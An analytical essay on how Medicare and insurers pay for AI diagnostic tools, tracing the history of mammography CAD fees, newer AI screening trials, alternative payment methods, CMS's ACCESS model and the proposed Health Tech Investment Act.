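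Private offices used computer-aided detection software on 81% of screening mammograms in 2008, and hospitals used it on 70%. If Medicare was still paying about $20 per use, it spent roughly $86 million on the software that year for screening alone.

Evidence that the software did not help was available by then. In 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California and colleagues published the study of 43 centres that found more biopsies, but no more cancers, after seven of them adopted the software. It covered 222,135 women in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington State between 1998 and 2002. The table shows the seven centres' results before and after:

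| Seven centres that adopted the software | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Callbacks per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |

After adoption, radiologists called back 31 more women per 1,000 and found almost no additional cancers. The rises in callbacks and biopsies were too large to be chance, but the small gains in sensitivity and cancers found could have been. The study included only 156 women with cancer whose mammograms were read with the software, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The seven centres had used it for an average of 18 months, so some radiologists may still have been learning.

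Lehman and her colleagues (2015) had far more data, all from digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009. They compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 that they read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical. Radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without it missed more cancers when they used it.

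Imaging Technology News (2015) reported that Fenton responded with an editorial arguing that Medicare should stop covering the software. The separate payment ended soon afterwards, but the AMA gave a different reason. *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016), in the AMA's coding guide CPT Assistant, explains that the panel combined the software with the mammogram because clinics typically used both together. The AMA deleted the software's two codes on January 1, 2017, according to a notice from the insurer EmblemHealth (2016). Medicare used its own combined codes during 2017 and switched to the AMA's in 2018, according to MLN Matters' *Replacement of Mammography HCPCS Codes* (2017). This may be why some accounts date the change to 2018.

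The fee lasted ten years after the first large study found no benefit. The coding panel removed it because the software had become common, which the fee had helped to bring about. No one was required to check whether women were better off.

### Would it be different with newer software?

Defenders of current mammogram software can reply that it is a different technology. Older programs looked for features that people had chosen, such as clusters of bright specks, while current programs learn from large collections of past mammograms. The results are different too. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reviews results from Denmark's national programme and from PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women. The table lists these alongside results from Sweden's MASAI trial and the seven American centres.

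| Screening | Cancers per 1,000, without software | With software | Change in callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, older software | 4.15 | 4.20 | 31% more |
| Sweden, AI | 5.0 | 6.4 | 8% more |
| Germany, AI | 5.7 | 6.7 | 2% fewer |
| Denmark, AI | 7.0 | 8.2 | About 20% fewer |

Only the Swedish researchers assigned women at random, and the 8% rise in callbacks in their trial could have been due to chance. Based on their final results, AI may also have helped radiologists catch the more dangerous cancers. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without. For the types that tend to grow faster, the counts were 43 and 59. They present these counts as descriptive, and the trial was not designed to test the differences.

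All three European countries normally use two readers, so a clinic there can save on staff by replacing one with AI. That saving makes the software worthwhile without an insurer's fee. Most American clinics have no second reader to replace. None of these studies measured what happens when a radiologist working alone adds AI, which is the service an American insurer would pay for.

More evidence is coming, though much of it will have the same limit. England launched a £10 million trial in November 2026 that is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial shares that limit because English screening also uses two readers.

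Software can also do things the old programs could not. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI picked out women who had clear mammograms but a high estimated risk of cancer. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. Here the software fee would be a small part of the bill, and an insurer would mostly be deciding whether to pay for the MRI scans.

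These results weaken the argument that Medicare should never pay for mammogram software, but they don't justify the old fee, which would have paid just as much for a program that missed cancers as for one that found them. The combined codes have the opposite fault, because they cover any program from any decade and so pay a clinic nothing more for buying a much better one.

### Who pays, and for what

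An insurer has roughly five ways to pay for an AI diagnostic tool.

| Method | Who bears the tool's cost | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for each use | The insurer and, through cost sharing, the patient | Using the tool often |
| Packaging into the scan | The hospital or clinic | Tools that save staff time or money |
| Temporary payment tied to evidence | The insurer at first, then whoever still wants the tool | Early use and, if the deadline is real, good studies |
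| Budget per patient | Whoever holds the budget | Avoiding costs before the budget period ends |
| Payment for results | The clinic, until it reaches the target | Reaching whatever the insurer measures |

**A fee for each use** is attractive mainly because everyone understands it. A clinic can look up the payment, subtract its costs and decide whether to use the tool. Abramoff and colleagues value this transparency, and prefer a permanent code to temporary schemes because a company can plan around it.

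The danger of overuse depends on the tool. Diabetic patients need an eye test about once a year and many go without, so a fee can't push use far beyond what patients need. A program that could run on every chest X-ray has no such limit. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) describes another conflict when developers charge per use. The developer gains by encouraging use, while a hospital with a fixed software budget may cut use without considering which patients need it.

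Jain and colleagues cite an estimate that commercial insurers pay about 2.8 times as much as Medicare for the AI eye test. A clinic seeking the most revenue would test its younger, privately insured patients first.

Abramoff and colleagues suggest a variation based on how Medicare pays for drugs that doctors give in their clinics. The clinic would buy the right to use the software, and Medicare would pay the average market price plus a set amount, so that developer and clinic both earn something. They concede that this would still risk overuse and require a permanent CPT code. It might also encourage high prices, since Medicare's usual markup for those drugs is 6%, or $6 on a $100 product and $60 on a $1,000 one.

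One method is to include the software in the payment for the scan, as Medicare has done for mammograms since 2017. The hospital then has good reason to drop a program that wastes radiologists' time. But if a tool finds more disease without saving time, the hospital has to pay for it from its general funds, which are tight. Jain and colleagues put total US spending on health information technology at about $46 billion, which also has to cover equipment, cybersecurity and salaries. About a tenth goes to the leading suppliers of patient record systems.

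An insurer could pay for an AI tool temporarily, for a few years, while the developer finds out whether patients benefit, and then make the payment permanent or end it depending on the evidence. Medicare already has versions of this, including coverage limited to patients in approved studies.

The mammogram fee shows how much it matters when a payment ends. The fee stopped only after nearly everyone had come to expect it. If Congress had instead allowed five years of payment from April 2001 and required proof of benefit to continue, the fee would have stopped in 2006. Radiologists were then using the software on somewhere between 39% and 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms, and most clinics had not yet built it into their routine.

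A single five-year deadline for all AI tools would also be too strict for screening tools and too generous for emergency tools. The MASAI screening trial took almost five years to produce its main result, so a developer that started a similar trial on the first day of payment would barely finish in time. A trial of a stroke tool could finish much sooner, because doctors can measure disability within months.

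### A fixed budget and a fee, for the same tool

Under a budget per patient, an insurer pays a clinic or group of clinics a set amount to look after each person for a year, and the clinic keeps what it doesn't spend. Abramoff and colleagues note that few American providers work under a budget this complete. Partial versions are common. In Medicare's accountable care organizations, doctors and hospitals still bill for each service but share the savings if their patients' total costs stay below a target. These groups saved Medicare $2.5 billion in 2025, their best result so far, and CMS wants more providers to join (LaPointe, 2026, *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth*). That figure covers all their care and doesn't show whether they buy more diagnostic AI.

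An invented example shows how the payment method changes a clinic's choice. A clinic has 1,000 patients, 200 of them at high risk, and can buy a program that looks for weak hearts in ordinary ECGs at $30 per analysis. One in ten patients who is tested gets a false alarm, which leads to a $200 heart ultrasound. Treating the true cases early avoids a total of $20,000 in hospital care among the high-risk patients and $8,000 among the other 800.

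With a fee of $50 per use, the clinic keeps $20 each time. The insurer pays for the ultrasounds and saves money when patients avoid hospital care. With a fixed budget, the clinic pays for everything and keeps any savings that arrive before the patient moves to another clinic. The table shows the clinic's gain or loss.

| The clinic analyses | Fee of $50 per use | Fixed budget, savings this year | Fixed budget, savings after patients leave |
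|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The 200 high-risk patients | $4,000 | $10,000 | –$10,000 |
| All 1,000 patients | $20,000 | –$22,000 | –$50,000 |

Under the fee, a clinic that looks only at its income would test everyone, leaving the insurer $42,000 worse off. Testing only the high-risk patients would have saved the insurer $6,000. The fixed budget leads the clinic to that better choice, but only when the savings come quickly. If they come years later, the clinic drops the program, even though it would help the high-risk patients just as much.

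Few diagnostic tools pay off within a year. Finding cancer early or catching diabetic eye disease in time mostly saves money later, and often for a different insurer. Budgets therefore suit tools that soon prevent an expensive event, such as a stroke or a return to the hospital.

Budgets that depend on how sick patients are could also reward a health plan more for recording a disease than for preventing it. Medicare pays private Medicare Advantage plans more for members with certain diagnoses. Abramoff and colleagues point out that using software to find more diabetic eye disease would at first raise the expected cost of a group of patients, and with it the payment. If treatment then made the patients healthier, the payment would fall. Jain and colleagues cite allegations that companies used FDA-cleared screening tools to add diagnoses to patients' records without providing any further care.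 They also cite reports of insurers using algorithms to refuse care after a hospital stay.

### Paying for results

An insurer can also pay only when patients receive recommended care, as quality bonuses for doctors do, or when patients get healthier. Quality bonuses often depend on reaching a threshold, which makes it hard to predict what a tool will earn. Abramoff and colleagues give the example of a Medicare measure that requires 80% of a practice's diabetic patients to have an eye examination each year. If a practice with 1,000 such patients already examines 400, then buys an AI camera and tests 300 more, it reaches 70% and typically earns nothing from the measure. The next 100 tests earn the whole bonus. The practice might decide not to start using the camera, although the first 300 patients would have benefited as much as the last 100.

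Developers sometimes price their products in a similar way. Jain and colleagues describe contracts in which a hospital pays a base fee plus a share of its savings, for example when software that detects worsening heart failure reduces readmissions. The developer then loses money if its product doesn't work. But both sides have to agree on what would have happened without the product, which is hard because readmission rates change for many reasons.

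### CMS's ACCESS model

CMS began ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), its largest test of paying for results through technology, on July 5, 2026. ACCESS pays organizations a fixed amount to manage a Medicare patient's long-term illness, usually with apps, connected devices and remote support, but they receive the full amount only if enough patients improve. According to Mondaq's *Access Granted*, the test will end on June 30, 2036, and new participants can apply until early 2033.

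ACCESS concerns chronic care and does not pay for diagnosis as such. It matters here because it is the government's most developed alternative to a fee for each service. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* lists four groups of conditions, and a separate document from CMS gives the yearly payments:

| Track | Conditions | Initial period | Follow-on period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | High blood pressure, abnormal cholesterol, obesity or prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
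| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | Diabetes, chronic kidney disease or disease from clogged arteries | $420 | $210 |
| Musculoskeletal | Chronic pain | $180 | None |
| Behavioral health | Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

The initial-period payment is $15 higher for each rural patient in the first two tracks, to help with the cost of sending out and supporting devices.

The results that affect payment are mostly simple measurements. *CMS ACCESS Model Update*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists blood pressure, weight, blood sugar, cholesterol, and scores for pain, function and mental health. CMS sets each patient's target relative to their starting condition, which makes it less profitable to recruit only people who are already nearly well. For 2026 and 2027, an organization receives full payment only if at least half of its patients meet all their targets. CMS also reduces the payment if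 too many patients get similar care from other Medicare providers, because it would then be paying twice.

Any provider enrolled in the part of Medicare that covers outpatient care can apply, except laboratories and medical equipment suppliers. A technology company that isn't enrolled can work with a provider that is. More than 150 organizations joined at the start, according to Axios' *Medicare's health tech spending test*, but some of the best-known digital health companies stayed out. Axios puts the lowest upfront payment at $7.50 per patient per month, which fits a yearly payment of $180 with half held back until the results are in.

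The main dispute so far is whether anyone can provide good care at these rates. *'The economics just don't work'*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports criticism of the rates for mental health care. Brandon Ballinger of Empirical Health, one of the participants, told Axios that the rates are workable if software does most of the work and doctors supervise. Both can be right, because the rates leave little room for long conversations with a therapist but more for a program that adjusts blood pressure medicine from home readings.

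CMS is expanding ACCESS before it knows whether the model works. In 2027 it will add chronic lung disease, substance use disorder and tobacco cessation, among others, according to *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026). Officials also want other insurers to adopt similar payments, according to *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* (Landi, 2026), and commercial insurers have promised to do so by the start of 2028. Medicare patients have been getting letters about the model, according to *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), from the independent pharmacists' group NCPA. No findings on patients' health or on costs have appeared, and the first patients won't complete a year until July 2027. To make the model permanent, the government would need CMS's actuaries to certify that it improved care without raising costs, or cut costs without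 harming care.

A participant could use an AI diagnostic tool, but would have to pay for it out of the fixed amount, and would use one only if it helped patients reach a target. An ECG program that leads to better blood pressure treatment might do that. The AI eye test probably would not, because the listed measures don't include eye disease, even though diabetes is one of the covered conditions. A coronary plaque analysis costs $950.50, more than twice the highest yearly payment.

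ACCESS also relies on results that clinics can measure repeatedly and cheaply, and diagnosis has few of these. Most chest X-rays show nothing wrong, and a program that correctly reports this doesn't change a measure such as the patient's blood pressure. CMS could pay for correct diagnoses instead, but it would have to find out which ones were correct, sometimes years later. It could also judge accuracy across groups of patients, by comparing interval cancers in clinics that use a program with those in clinics that don't. But a single clinic's figures would be mostly noise, since MASAI enrolled more than 100,000 women and still could not show a clear difference.

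### The argument in Washington

Device makers want a separate payment they can count on for several years. The Health Tech Investment Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced in 2025, would place FDA-authorized AI services in the new technology groups of Medicare's outpatient system for at least five years. CMS would collect claims during that time and then set a lasting price. AdvaMed supports the bill. Supporters argue that investors won't fund a company whose income could vanish in the next annual rule, and that hospitals won't sign contracts for a tool that CMS may stop paying for separately a year later.

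The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. CMS's July 2026 proposal for software would have achieved part of the bill's aim by moving services that already had separate payment into new technology groups, but it would not have guaranteed that they stayed there for five years.

The bill's weakness is that it would collect only five years of claims data, which show how often hospitals used a tool and what they charged, not whether it helped patients. The government had plenty of such data about mammogram software, and they made the software look like a great success. If Congress made the fifth year of payment depend on a study of patients' care or health, developers would still get predictable income, and Medicare would have a reason to stop paying for tools that don't work.

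The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress and examined payment for software in its June 2024 report, has long favoured paying one amount for a larger set of services because hospitals then have to weigh the cost of each additional service. Separate payment removes that pressure and can encourage overuse. It can also make Medicare accept a high price for a product that has no competitor.

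Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Stanford, also worry that AI could raise the cost of care without necessarily improving it. According to Axios, the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which assesses digital health products, estimates that remote monitoring for diabetes adds about $2,000 a year to a commercial insurer's spending per user, while programs for managing digestive illness save nearly $1,900. Neither is a diagnostic tool, but the difference is a good reason to doubt any general claim that medical software saves or wastes money.

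A third group wants payment to depend on what the tool achieves. Abramoff and colleagues say a payment method should, among other things, benefit patients, protect against overuse, offer developers a fairly short path to payment and let buyers estimate costs in advance. No existing method does all of this well, so they advise developers to pursue both fees and quality bonuses, though they say small companies may not be able to afford both. Jain and colleagues put more weight on testing. They want each health system to estimate a tool's benefit before buying it and check the estimate afterwards, using shared standards and software to limit the cost.

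Dogra and colleagues mention proposals to reward access as well as outcomes. Rewarding access might matter for the AI eye test, because a flat fee pays a clinic the same whether the patient would have seen an eye doctor anyway or has never had the examination. An insurer could pay more for testing patients who have missed earlier examinations, whom it can identify from its own records. This would direct money toward the clinics that fee-for-service helps least, including small practices far from a specialist. Rewarding access would not be enough by itself, because testing more people does not help them if the results are wrong.

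In December 2025, the health department requested comments on how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. According to Discoveries in Health Policy, the department acknowledged in the part on payment that government fee-for-service programs can be slow to recognize valuable new treatments. The request did not change any payment rule.
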